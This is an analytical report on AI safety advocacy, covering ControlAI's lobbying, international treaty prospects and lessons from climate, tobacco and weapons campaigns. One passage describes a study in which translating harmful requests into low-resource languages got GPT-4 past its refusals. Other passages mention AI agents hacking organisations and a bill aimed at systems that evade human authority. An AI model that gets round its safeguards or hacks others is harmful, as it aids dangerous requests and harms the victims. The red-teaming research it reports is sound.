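ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, provides the best evidence that a few advocates can win over many legislators. Its staff brief politicians one at a time on the risk of extinction from AI, then ask them to sign a statement that describes superintelligence as a danger to national and global security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

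ControlAI began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By 5 May 2026, about three staff had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from members of the Commons and Lords and the rest from members of devolved legislatures. Roughly half of the politicians they met who weren't already supporters signed. These figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft.

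ControlAI's advantage shrinks after adjusting for staff numbers. It won about 31 signatures per staff member per year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, won 246 in five and a half years with one or two people working on Parliament, or between 22 and 45 per person per year, so the two campaigns look about equally efficient. ControlAI's rate is still more impressive, because Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started, while very few British politicians had heard of superintelligence.

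None of this has changed British law yet. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The bill would ban superintelligence, defined as an AI system that could seriously damage British security by getting round or disabling human authorities (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). The government would also have to monitor and restrict the "precursors" that developers might use to build one. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

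Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave Sobel's bill little chance of getting much past its second reading, due on 13 November. It also reports that the government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. ControlAI had advised on an amendment to create such a power.

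lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one with ControlAI. ControlAI's campaign mostly reaches politicians who don't run departments, so it can win many signatures without changing what the government does.

ControlAI has one employee in Canada, which has none of the leading frontier developers. The group says it has briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months and testified before four parliamentary committees. More than 30 MPs and senators supported its Canadian campaign at launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The campaign asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligent AI with other countries.

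Canada's government has moved some way in this direction. Prime Minister Mark Carney called in September for a global "technology stability" body. But *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (CityNews, 2026) reports that his AI minister didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether AI poses an existential risk. It is unclear how much ControlAI contributed to the government's shift, because Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, had warned of the danger for years, and that month the news was full of similar warnings from people inside the AI companies.

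ControlAI has found it harder to meet politicians in Washington than in Canada. By lgonza's figures, its one Canadian employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. In a similar period, the equivalent of 1.2 staff in the United States met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. An advocate can evidently meet many more legislators where few lobbyists compete for their time, even if each one has less power over AI companies.

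ControlAI also has one person in Germany. Its founders believe strongly in leverage, but they hired in countries without a leading frontier AI company because they want an international agreement.

### Which governments does a treaty need?

ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues in the opinion article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that superintelligence would threaten every country wherever it was built, so an American ban must come with an international policy, starting with bilateral agreements. That would require someone to persuade other governments.

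A treaty doesn't need every government equally, though. A pause that a hundred countries signed without the United States and China would stop very little. States without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty to ban them, but no nuclear power has joined it. After the two leading countries, the most useful signatories would be those that make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them, such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Governments rich enough to host a company that wanted to escape American rules would also matter, including several in the Gulf. Chesterman notes that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions. By this reasoning, an advocate in Seoul or Abu Dhabi could fill a gap, while one in a small country with no chip industry or large data centres would do little to make a treaty more effective.

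The closest thing to a test came on 21 September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It urges companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that 22 leaders signed, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

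The United States and China did not sign. Nor did Britain, France, Japan or India, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* ("More than 20 countries issue joint statement urging binding safety measures for frontier AI"). The statement remained open for signature, so some may have signed later.

The list of signatories doesn't match where advocates are concentrated. Britain has ControlAI and the largest protests, and France has one of PauseAI's strongest chapters, but neither government was among the first to sign. Singapore and South Africa signed although neither had a public campaign on catastrophic risk. Finland and Norway, which started the effort, had no PauseAI chapter leader in early 2026.

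The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave his reasons in a Facebook post, writing that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation. The article also describes several incidents that summer in which AI systems hacked other organisations. News of such incidents can apparently persuade a government without help from local campaigners.

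But signing committed these governments to almost nothing, because the statement isn't binding and includes no call to slow down. Agreeing to a treaty that made the Emirates turn away a large data centre would be much harder, and a government would probably want some support at home first. The September statement doesn't show whether local advocates could provide that support.

### Campaigns that look Western

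A common objection to an American ban is that it would weaken the United States against its competitors, above all China. A campaign whose members all live in the West does little to calm this fear, because none of them can speak for the Chinese side. Adding advocates in Nairobi or Jakarta wouldn't help much either, since an American senator who worries about Chinese laboratories wants evidence about China. Chinese law prevents PauseAI from starting a chapter in Beijing to provide it.

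Advocates outside North America and Europe might have more effect on China than on the United States. Chinese state media called the American AI leaders' proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and Pakistan warned of "gatekeeping". Those charges would be harder to make against a campaign started by South Africans or Brazilians. China also prefers to deal with AI through the United Nations, where developing countries are the majority. Zeng and colleagues favour a UN-centred system because countries acting alone struggle to constrain AI. If Beijing cares what other developing countries think there, campaigners in those countries could influence it indirectly.

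That argument rests on several guesses. South Africa and Kenya signed the September statement, but China still did not. Nobody has yet run a large campaign for AI safety from a developing country, so there is no evidence of how Beijing would respond to one.

A campaign's location can be used against it. RedState's *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an article on a conservative American website, attacks the Sanders bill as a foreign import and repeats a claim that it "was drafted in London". The article's evidence is weaker than that claim. It quotes TIME as reporting that ControlAI wrote the British bill and was consulted on the American one.

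The same article objected to the bill's aim of preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". Trump's remark about a "globalist scheme" appeals to a similar suspicion. A single organisation with offices on every continent could therefore hurt the cause in Washington even if it helped in Pretoria. Separate national groups with local leaders would be harder to attack in this way. They would also avoid looking like branches of an American project, which has been a problem for Latin American programmes.

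### Who gets a say in the rules

Most countries have had no part in writing the main international documents on AI. The UN's AI advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states had joined none of seven major governance initiatives outside the UN, and that only seven had joined all of them. Chesterman, the advisory body's principal researcher, notes that those seven were the members of the G7.

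Leaving countries out also affects the content of the rules. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that frameworks such as the OECD's AI principles are spreading without the participation of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and may not suit those countries' laws, economies or ability to enforce them. They point to the African Union's AI strategy as an alternative. It covers environmental damage and the loss of African knowledge and culture, which the European Union's risk categories don't single out.

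The network of government AI safety institutes, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is no more representative. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are in the Global South. India also has an institute but isn't among the eleven.

Legitimacy affects enforcement, because a government that had no say in a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it. But wide participation can also produce weak rules. More than 90 countries, including China and the United States, signed the New Delhi summit declaration, whose commitments are voluntary. The G7 countries could probably agree on stricter rules, but those rules would be incomplete without China.

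Giving more governments a seat is also different from having more advocates. A campaigner in Lusaka can't get Zambia into a closed meeting, but can make sure that any officials who attend have heard of loss of control over AI, and can question them when they come home.

Whether officials must listen to advocates depends on the country. Adams and colleagues found working channels for civil society to influence AI policy in only 36 of the 135 countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI 2026. Of the 135, 126 have made a commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 have set up an independent oversight body, and the average index score is about 35 out of 100. Where a framework covers a subject, researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the Global South. An advocate in a country without working channels would have to rely on the press or personal contacts,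 and might spend years getting a law that nobody enforces.

International meetings have opened up somewhat more. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes civil society's role at each summit. Few civil-society groups got into the Bletchley Park summit. In Paris they sat on a steering committee and in working groups, but had limited access to the main event. India went further in New Delhi by setting up working groups before the summit, putting civil-society sessions on the main programme and letting in the general public. Hickok and colleagues helped run one of the side events, which drew more than 400 people.

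These sessions had little connection to the decisions. On the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and company executives, the organisers kept civil society out. Hickok and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", in which groups are invited to speak more and more often but have no part in setting the agenda. They put much of the blame on the summits' lack of a permanent organisation. They also fear that fewer groups from poorer countries will attend in Geneva in 2027, because of the cost and because the summit is moving back to Europe.

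At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, Raman Jit Singh Chima addressed the part of the meeting meant for governments. Chima spoke for the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil-society network with 73 member organisations and 44 associates in more than 60 countries. Chima said that countries were still struggling to govern the internet properly when AI put them under pressure to leap ahead, and asked delegates to learn from older UN processes in which governments, companies and civil society had worked together (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, Chima, 2026).

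Digital-rights groups are well placed to use openings like this because they have attended UN meetings for decades, while AI safety groups are mostly absent. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that, apart from the Global Dialogue itself, fewer than five of the main AI safety organisations spend any time on the UN. The head of CeSIA believes the think tank was the first to give private presentations on loss of control at three major international institutions. If so, the biggest gap in international representation may be that the field itself has not turned up, and a donor could partly fix this by hiring people in Geneva and New York. Both cities are in the West, but the delegates there come from all over the world.

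### Failures that people find locally

Another reason to spread the work is that people in different places notice different faults. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published, independent audits of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 from the past ten years. Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

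The audits that exist found serious problems. One Latin American government used a program to score 3.9 million children for their risk of abuse or neglect. The auditors found that it mostly detected poverty and often scored children who weren't in its training data. Three Indian audits found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian faces and voices than on Western test data. In Buenos Aires, two local organisations challenged a police facial recognition system meant only for finding fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who weren't on the fugitive list, and a court declared it unconstitutional.

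The Buenos Aires case depended on local plaintiffs. Outsiders often can't get access. When Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, the authorities wouldn't let it examine the program. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the main shortage is money rather than skill, and that development banks and foundations should require an independent audit of the systems they pay for. Their own organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit from that requirement. The failures are well documented, but they are harms from ordinary use rather than catastrophes.

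Of all local knowledge, knowledge of languages bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but much of this training is in English. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and two colleagues at Brown University gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard set of 520 harmful requests. In English, it gave useful help with fewer than 1% of them. The researchers then translated the requests into several languages with little training data, such as Zulu. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave useful help in at least one of these languages.

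GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap could be quite different in current models. But the test shows that a safeguard can look almost perfect in English and fail in other languages. People anywhere in the world can exploit such a weakness with free translation software, so someone who wanted help with a weapon wouldn't need to speak Zulu.

But the team found this weakness from Rhode Island, using Google Translate. A company in San Francisco could run the same test in a hundred languages without hiring anyone abroad. Native speakers are more useful for what machine translation handles badly, such as slang, mixed languages and subtly wrong answers. They can also find faults that depend on local society. MiJaBench, by a Brazilian team, found that models protect some minority groups better than others. These are good reasons to pay testers in Lagos and São Paulo, but weaker reasons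 to pay campaigners there, unless companies ignore the testers' findings and somebody has to make them public.

### The first advocate or the sixty-first

Whether to place a new advocate in Washington or in a country with none depends on how much each extra advocate adds. The United States already has about 60 full-time advocates on AI governance.

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that American support for a strong treaty is worth 100 points and another country's support is worth less, depending on its role in AI. Suppose also that the first advocate in any country raises the chance of its government's support by one percentage point. The first advocate in Washington then added one point (1% of 100). The first advocate in a country worth 10 points would add 0.1.

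What the 61st advocate in Washington adds depends on how quickly the value of extra people falls. The table gives three possibilities.

| Value of each extra advocate in Washington | Gain from the 61st | Points a new country must be worth to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.0 | 100 |
| Falls with the square root of the number of advocates | 0.13 | 13 |
| Falls in proportion to the number of advocates | 0.016 | 1.6 |

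If every advocate adds as much as the first, the next one always adds more in Washington. If the value falls in proportion, so that the tenth advocate adds a tenth as much as the first, a country has to be worth only 1.6 points for its first advocate to match Washington's 61st. South Korea, as a chipmaker, might be worth 10 points, and its first advocate would then add about six times as much as Washington's 61st. In the middle case, the Korean advocate would add slightly less than the one in Washington. The first advocate in a small country worth half a point would add less in all three cases.

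Other assumptions shift these thresholds. If a government has no working channel for civil society and the first advocate there is therefore half as effective, the country must be worth twice as much. If salaries there are a quarter of American ones, a donor comparing value per dollar can accept a country worth a quarter as much.

The evidence on how fast the value of additional advocates falls is mixed. CeSIA's head counts only 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, about 7% of the total, which suggests that the 61st advocate would still have plenty of people to talk to. On the other hand, CeSIA's staff have often heard that an institution was "already covered", only to find that one person had given one talk there in 2023. The first serious visitor to a ministry in Seoul or Brasília may find the same.

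The example also assumes that one person can make a difference alone. CeSIA's head argues that policymakers, like the public, need to hear a message several times from different people. If so, a single advocate in Seoul might achieve almost nothing, and a donor should compare three people there with three more in Washington. Suppose the three Koreans together raised the chance of their government's support by three percentage points. They would add 0.3, while the three Americans would add about 0.05 if the value of extra advocates falls in proportion, or 0.38 if it falls with the square root. The ranking is the same as before, but the donor has to commit three times as much money to a country where the field has no record.

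## How did other international campaigns build strength in poorer countries?

Campaigns on climate change, tobacco, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons have each recruited groups in at least 76 countries, while PauseAI had chapter leaders in only 13 in early 2026. These campaigns also began with a few organisations, mostly in rich countries, and had to find money and partners to expand into other countries. The table compares them and lists separately the Bloomberg Initiative, which funds much of the tobacco work in poorer countries.

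| Campaign | Groups and countries | Main sources of money | Who sets priorities | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Network | 2,500+ in 150+ | Varies by region | Regional networks jointly | Pressure at the UN climate talks |
| Framework Convention Alliance (tobacco) | 500+ in 100+ | Western funders | Members, by debate | 2003 treaty |
| Bloomberg Initiative (tobacco) | Work in 110+ countries | Michael Bloomberg | Donor and its American partners | Share of the credit for stronger laws |
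| International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons | 731 in 113 | European governments, foundations, religious groups | International steering group | 2017 ban treaty |
| Stop Killer Robots | 301 in 76 | Mostly through one Geneva foundation | Steering committee of nine groups | Two more years of talks |

### How activists reach across borders

*Activists Beyond Borders* (Keck and Sikkink, 1998) describes a "boomerang" pattern, in which a local group that can't get its own government to listen contacts allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments, or an international body such as the World Bank, to put pressure on the group's government. In the 1980s, for example, Brazilian rubber tappers who were losing their forest to ranchers teamed up with American environmentalists. The environmentalists lobbied the development banks that were lending Brazil money for roads into the Amazon,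 and one bank suspended its loan. The Americans had access to the banks, and the tappers' involvement made it hard to dismiss the campaign as foreigners meddling in Brazil.

Keck and Sikkink thought transnational advocacy networks worked best when vulnerable people were being physically harmed and a short, clear chain of causes led to someone responsible. The networks also did well when the law denied people equal opportunity.

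In *The Uneven Geography of Global Civil Society* (2005), the sociologists Jackie Smith and Dawn Wiest found that people in rich countries belonged to more cross-border campaign organisations, but that poor countries weren't systematically shut out. Countries with strong ties to international institutions participated more, while ties to the world economy were less closely linked to participation. This is a correlation, but it makes sense because UN meetings give activists from different countries a reason to meet and governments a reason to listen to them.

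### Climate: regional networks and arguments about the North

Climate Action Network began in 1989. According to its own history, it had several dozen member organisations in seven regional networks by 1993, and nearly 150 groups had joined by the first annual UN climate conference, in Berlin in 1995. It had about 700 members by the early 2010s and over 1,900 by the time of the *Annual Report 2023* from USCAN, its American branch. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the total at more than 2,500. The growth fits Smith and Wiest's finding, since the UN talks gave groups everywhere a meeting to prepare for each year.

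Climate Action Network is a federation of regional and national branches, called nodes, that run their own affairs. Its *Annual Report 2011* (2021) maps 15 nodes, eight of them in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia. A group in Kampala could therefore join an Eastern African network and work on that region's problems without becoming a branch of an organisation in Brussels.

Money is much less evenly spread across the network. CAN Europe has 217 member organisations in 40 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It gets core funding from the European Commission and the Kann Rasmussen Foundation as well as from its members, according to its *Annual report 2024* (2025). Climate Action Network, the international network, acknowledged in its *Annual Report 2021* (2022) that unequal resources, especially in Southern nodes, were a major obstacle to its work. Since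 2019 a shared fund has given small grants for basic costs to every node that is short of money. The network says the effect has been tremendous, though it has an interest in saying so.

All of Climate Action Network's nodes sent representatives to the February 2016 meeting in Berlin that settled its six priorities, one of which was to draw attention to vulnerable communities (Climate Action Network's *Annual Report 2016* (2021)). But being represented at meetings doesn't settle arguments about who is in charge. In 1991, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi accused an American think tank of "environmental colonialism". They objected that its tables, which ranked India, China and Brazil among the biggest polluters, played down how little each Indian or Chinese person emitted. Groups that considered Climate Action Network too friendly to carbon trading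 and too dominated by big Northern organisations formed a rival network, Climate Justice Now!, at the 2007 UN conference in Bali.

The two sides have since learned to cooperate. Climate Action Network's *CAN International Annual Report 2023-2024* describes joint planning with the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, Indigenous peoples' groups and trade unions for the network's main campaign of 2023, which sought a UN decision on ending fossil fuels. That year's UN climate conference in Dubai called on countries to move away from fossil fuels but set no date for ending their use. In 2024 the network turned to money for poorer countries. Governments agreed on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, while developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion. It is impossible to say how much of either result the network caused, because many governments, scientists and companies were also lobbying.

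### Tobacco: a treaty alliance, then a billionaire

The tobacco campaign had much clearer results. Between 1999 and 2003, governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty under the World Health Organization (WHO) that commits countries to measures such as advertising bans and health warnings. *Civil society and the negotiation of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Mamudu and Glantz, 2009) describes how anti-smoking groups around the world came together in the Framework Convention Alliance to influence the negotiators.

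According to *State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, governments gave WHO money in the 1990s to help set up an alliance of non-governmental organisations that lobbied them. The governments wanted the negotiations on tobacco control to end in a treaty. Canada was a strong supporter. Brazil and Thailand, which had already made progress against smoking at home, saw the talks as a chance to lead other countries.

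Action on Smoking and Health, a Washington-based organisation, ran the alliance's secretariat for 17 years. Huber and Arendt-Manning (2025), in *WHO FCTC*, quote an outside assessment from 2005 that described the alliance as funded by the West but having a "democratic and egalitarian feel", with members arguing over strategy and even grants. Each member lobbied its own government in whatever way worked in its country. At the negotiating sessions, members met every day to agree on a common position, briefed delegates and published a morning newsletter.

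Laurent Huber was the alliance's first director, so he has reason to praise it, but he also quotes Gregory Jacob, an American delegate who disagreed with many of its positions and still credited it with "tremendous influence". Its allies included India, Thailand, the Pacific and Caribbean islands and all of Africa, and together they defeated tobacco-producing countries that wanted a weak, non-binding text. Once the treaty was open for signature, the alliance's campaigners went door to door at the UN missions in New York. They also ran workshops in all six WHO regions and gave small grants to groups working on ratification. The treaty now has 182 countries and the European Union as members, although Huber and Arendt-Manning acknowledge that implementation has been slow.

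Taking part also seems to have strengthened local groups. Officials and experts interviewed for *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control*, a study of 12 countries, said the treaty negotiations had increased civil society involvement in Kenya, Brazil and Pakistan. The Kenyans credited the treaty with very active organisations that help the government with tobacco control and hold it to account. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*, which compares six sub-Saharan countries, found that countries' responses to the treaty depended on factors such as leaders' priorities and the tobacco industry's presence. Malawi, which relies heavily on tobacco exports, was the only one of the six that had not joined the treaty.

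Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York, provided the large sums for tobacco control. By 2023 his commitments since 2005 had passed $1.58 billion, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, and the programme covered more than 110 low- and middle-income countries. Tobacco Reporter's *Bloomberg Commits Millions to Tobacco Control* reports that the 2023 round consisted of $280 million for poorer countries and $140 million to reduce vaping among American teenagers. *Bloomberg’s Commitment to Curb Tobacco Use Now Totals $1.5 Billion* reports that roughly $1 billion of the total was for poorer countries.

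Groups in poorer countries can apply for tobacco-control grants of $50,000 to $250,000 a year, according to a 2026 call for proposals listed by fundsforNGOs. Even the smallest grant is several times what PauseAI Kenya has ever raised. Two American non-profits manage the programme, and applicants must work on changing policy through higher tobacco taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising bans or warnings on packets. The donor has therefore largely set the goals, though local groups choose how to campaign for them. Bloomberg also helped to fund Uruguay's legal defence when the cigarette company Philip Morris challenged the country's packaging rules before an international tribunal, a case Uruguay won in 2016.

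*The role of organized civil society in tobacco control* (Marcet Champagne, Sebrié and Schoj, 2010) found that Latin American tobacco-control groups became more professional over these years but still performed some of their roles weakly. Bloomberg Philanthropies counts 328 strong national tobacco-control policies, up from 60 in 2007. Dividing $1 billion by the 268 extra policies gives about $3.7 million for each, but the true cost per policy must be higher because governments would have adopted some of them anyway. Coverage is uneven. New Vision's *Global tobacco control drive gets sh71b injection* singles out Mauritius and describes most of Africa as lagging behind.

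Bloomberg's organisation lists 35.2 million lives saved among the achievements of its initiative, but The Bangladesh Today, citing WHO, attributes the same number to tobacco control in general, which is more plausible. The contribution of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is also disputed. Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, compared smoking trends in 170 countries before and after ratification and found that smoking among people under 25 fell faster afterwards. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, looked at total cigarette consumption and found that it did not fall faster worldwide after 2003, because consumption in poorer and Asian countries rose above its earlier trend. China probably explains part of the disagreement, since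 its people smoke more than 40% of the world's cigarettes and Paraje and colleagues left it out.

### Nuclear weapons: a majority without the powers that matter

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) started in Australia in 2007 and is now based in Geneva. It unites peace, medical, religious and environmental groups around the single demand of a ban on nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize.

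Governments in poorer countries were among the main sponsors of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, along with Austria and Ireland, led the 2016 UN General Assembly resolution that started the negotiations. South Africa was particularly influential because it had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away from the talks, so only countries without nuclear weapons voted for the treaty.

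By the end of 2025, 74 countries had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and another 25 had signed it, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). ICAN had 731 partner organisations in 113 countries. Nine organisations remained on its steering group, four of which work from or for Africa, Indonesia, Latin America and the Pacific. Most of ICAN's money still comes from rich countries. Its donors include the governments of Austria, Malta and New Zealand, the city and canton of Geneva, several Western foundations and Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist organisation with roots in Japan.

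Where governments are sympathetic, ICAN concentrates on getting them to make the treaty law. Its partners in Ghana met officials and others before parliament approved the treaty unanimously in 2025, and ICAN helped run workshops for decision-makers in Eswatini and Mozambique. In countries that host American nuclear weapons or rely on them for protection, ICAN looks for support below the national level. Athens, for instance, is one of 1,070 cities and towns that want their national governments to sign the treaty.

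The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) runs on a small budget. It spent about 2.3 million Swiss francs in 2025, roughly what the nuclear powers spend on their arsenals in 15 minutes. Poorer countries gave the campaign enough votes to make a ban on nuclear weapons international law, but those votes couldn't force any country to disarm. ICAN reports that the nuclear powers spent more than $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, about 11% more than the year before, and that six of them enlarged their arsenals in 2025. The treaty may have had some effect on finance. ICAN and PAX, a Dutch peace group, found that the number of institutions with significant investments in nuclear weapons companies fell by 23% after the treaty took effect in 2021.

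### Autonomous weapons: 163 votes and a veto

Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013, campaigns for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

Stop Killer Robots has drawn heavily on groups that already existed. Mines Action Canada, which came out of the campaign against landmines, handled its staff and money until 2025. In Bogotá, the Colombian Campaign Against Landmines organised a workshop on autonomous weapons for members of Congress. In Paraguay, the digital-rights organisation TEDIC turned its office into an exhibition on AI and automated violence for more than 200 visitors, and persuaded another member of parliament to sign the campaign's pledge. A Latin American security network and PAX both sit on the steering bodies of Stop Killer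 Robots and ICAN. People who already knew how to lobby a foreign ministry could therefore take up the new subject.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition gets most of its money through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. From August to December 2025, its first months as an independent Swiss association, it spent about 480,000 francs, including 68,000 (14%) for national programmes. It also pays for campaigners to travel. In May 2025 it sponsored 19 people from 16 countries to attend UN consultations in New York. Nine of those were developing countries, including Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. In August 2024 it brought people to Geneva from countries including Argentina, Egypt, Nigeria and Pakistan (Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025)).

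The coalition's biggest regional success came in Costa Rica. Campaigners held a global meeting there just before a conference that the Costa Rican government organised with FUNPADEM, a non-governmental organisation (International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots global meeting showcases campaign's strength*). The conference ended on 24 February 2023 with the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership*). The conference also brought in Caribbean countries that had no seat at the talks in Geneva (Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*). West African governments issued a similar communiqué from Freetown in 2024.

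The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's members to negotiate rules. allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. Most African countries voted in favour, but Burundi and the Republic of Congo abstained.

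A month later the convention's members met in Geneva. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing negotiations, but the proposal failed. On 21 November the conference agreed that experts would "elaborate" a possible agreement over two years (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and activists blamed Russia and the United States. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that countries had only agreed to keep talking for a 14th year.

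The nuclear campaign avoided this problem by using the General Assembly, where a majority could start negotiations even if the nuclear powers objected. The autonomous weapons campaign could do the same and would probably get a treaty faster, but without the countries that build most of the weapons.

### Who throws the boomerang?

Few of these cases follow Keck and Sikkink's pattern exactly, because the governments of Ghana and Costa Rica were willing to listen. Local groups and foreign allies helped them act, and those governments then put pressure on more powerful ones. Uruguay's tobacco case is closer to the pattern, since outside money and lawyers helped the country resist a company, but there too the government was on the campaigners' side.

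An AI safety campaign would probably run in the same direction. A campaigner in Nairobi can reach Kenyan officials without foreign help but has almost no way to reach Congress. An American campaigner whose government rejects international controls could work with allies in Kenya to get Kenyan diplomats to raise the subject with Washington. Advocates in China would have the most use for foreign allies who could press their government from outside, but China's law on foreign organisations makes it risky to seek their help.

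Smith and Wiest's research also gives some reason for optimism, since Kenya, Brazil and South Africa already take part in many international bodies. But the institutions that deal with AI are new. The UN dialogue on AI has met only once, while climate campaigners have had an annual UN conference since 1995.

### Where AI differs

People in poorer countries could see the harms that the older campaigns opposed. Kenyans knew smokers who had died of cancer. Survivors of nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, the Marshall Islands and French Polynesia speak at ICAN's events. allAfrica cites a UN figure of more than 1,630 civilians killed by drones in Sudan between January and October 2026. There is no evidence that those drones chose their own targets, but people who live with drone attacks need little persuading that weapons that do so would be dangerous.

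Campaigners who warn about AI escaping human control have no survivors who can speak at conferences. The chain of causes from a training run in California to a death in Mombasa is also long and, so far, hypothetical, whereas Keck and Sikkink thought a network needed a short, clear one. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* attributes low awareness partly to the lack of any incident that the public could easily understand. It cites Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, as arguing that a disaster changes minds only if people already believe such an event would prove the danger, quickly recognise it when it happens, and see an obvious next step. AI agents have broken into several organisations' computers since that essay appeared, but a hacked server in another country is much less vivid than a hospital ward.

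Governments' interests are different too. Most countries that signed the nuclear treaty had no nuclear weapons and didn't want them, whereas many African governments see AI as a way to grow their economies. A campaign would have to convince them that limits on the most powerful models wouldn't deprive them of the useful ones. The tobacco treaty also worked one country at a time. The United States never ratified it, but Kenya could still protect its people by banning cigarette advertising. Kenya can't protect itself from a frontier model by passing its own law, so in this respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons.

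AI is also moving much faster than these campaigns did. Climate Action Network took 37 years to reach its present size, and ICAN took ten years to get a treaty that the nuclear powers reject. More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, which are partly an AI problem, has produced no treaty. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador at the November meeting, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The head of CeSIA thinks a catastrophe is plausibly only a few years away. Governments did adopt treaties on climate and tobacco within about four years of the founding of Climate Action Network and the tobacco alliance. But the 1992 UN climate convention set no binding limits on emissions, and the tobacco alliance had decades of medical evidence, a UN agency in charge of the talks and government funding to help set it up.

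## What would it take to build public-facing AI safety work in under-represented regions?

A lasting public campaign needs paid staff, an institution to employ them, allies, money, and a message that makes sense locally. Some of these exist in Latin America, Africa and Asia, but seldom together in the same country. Argentina has people with training but no public campaign, and Kenya's campaign has almost no money. Southeast Asian governments have promised to work together on AI safety, but few people in the region press them about catastrophic risk.

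### Paid leaders who train others

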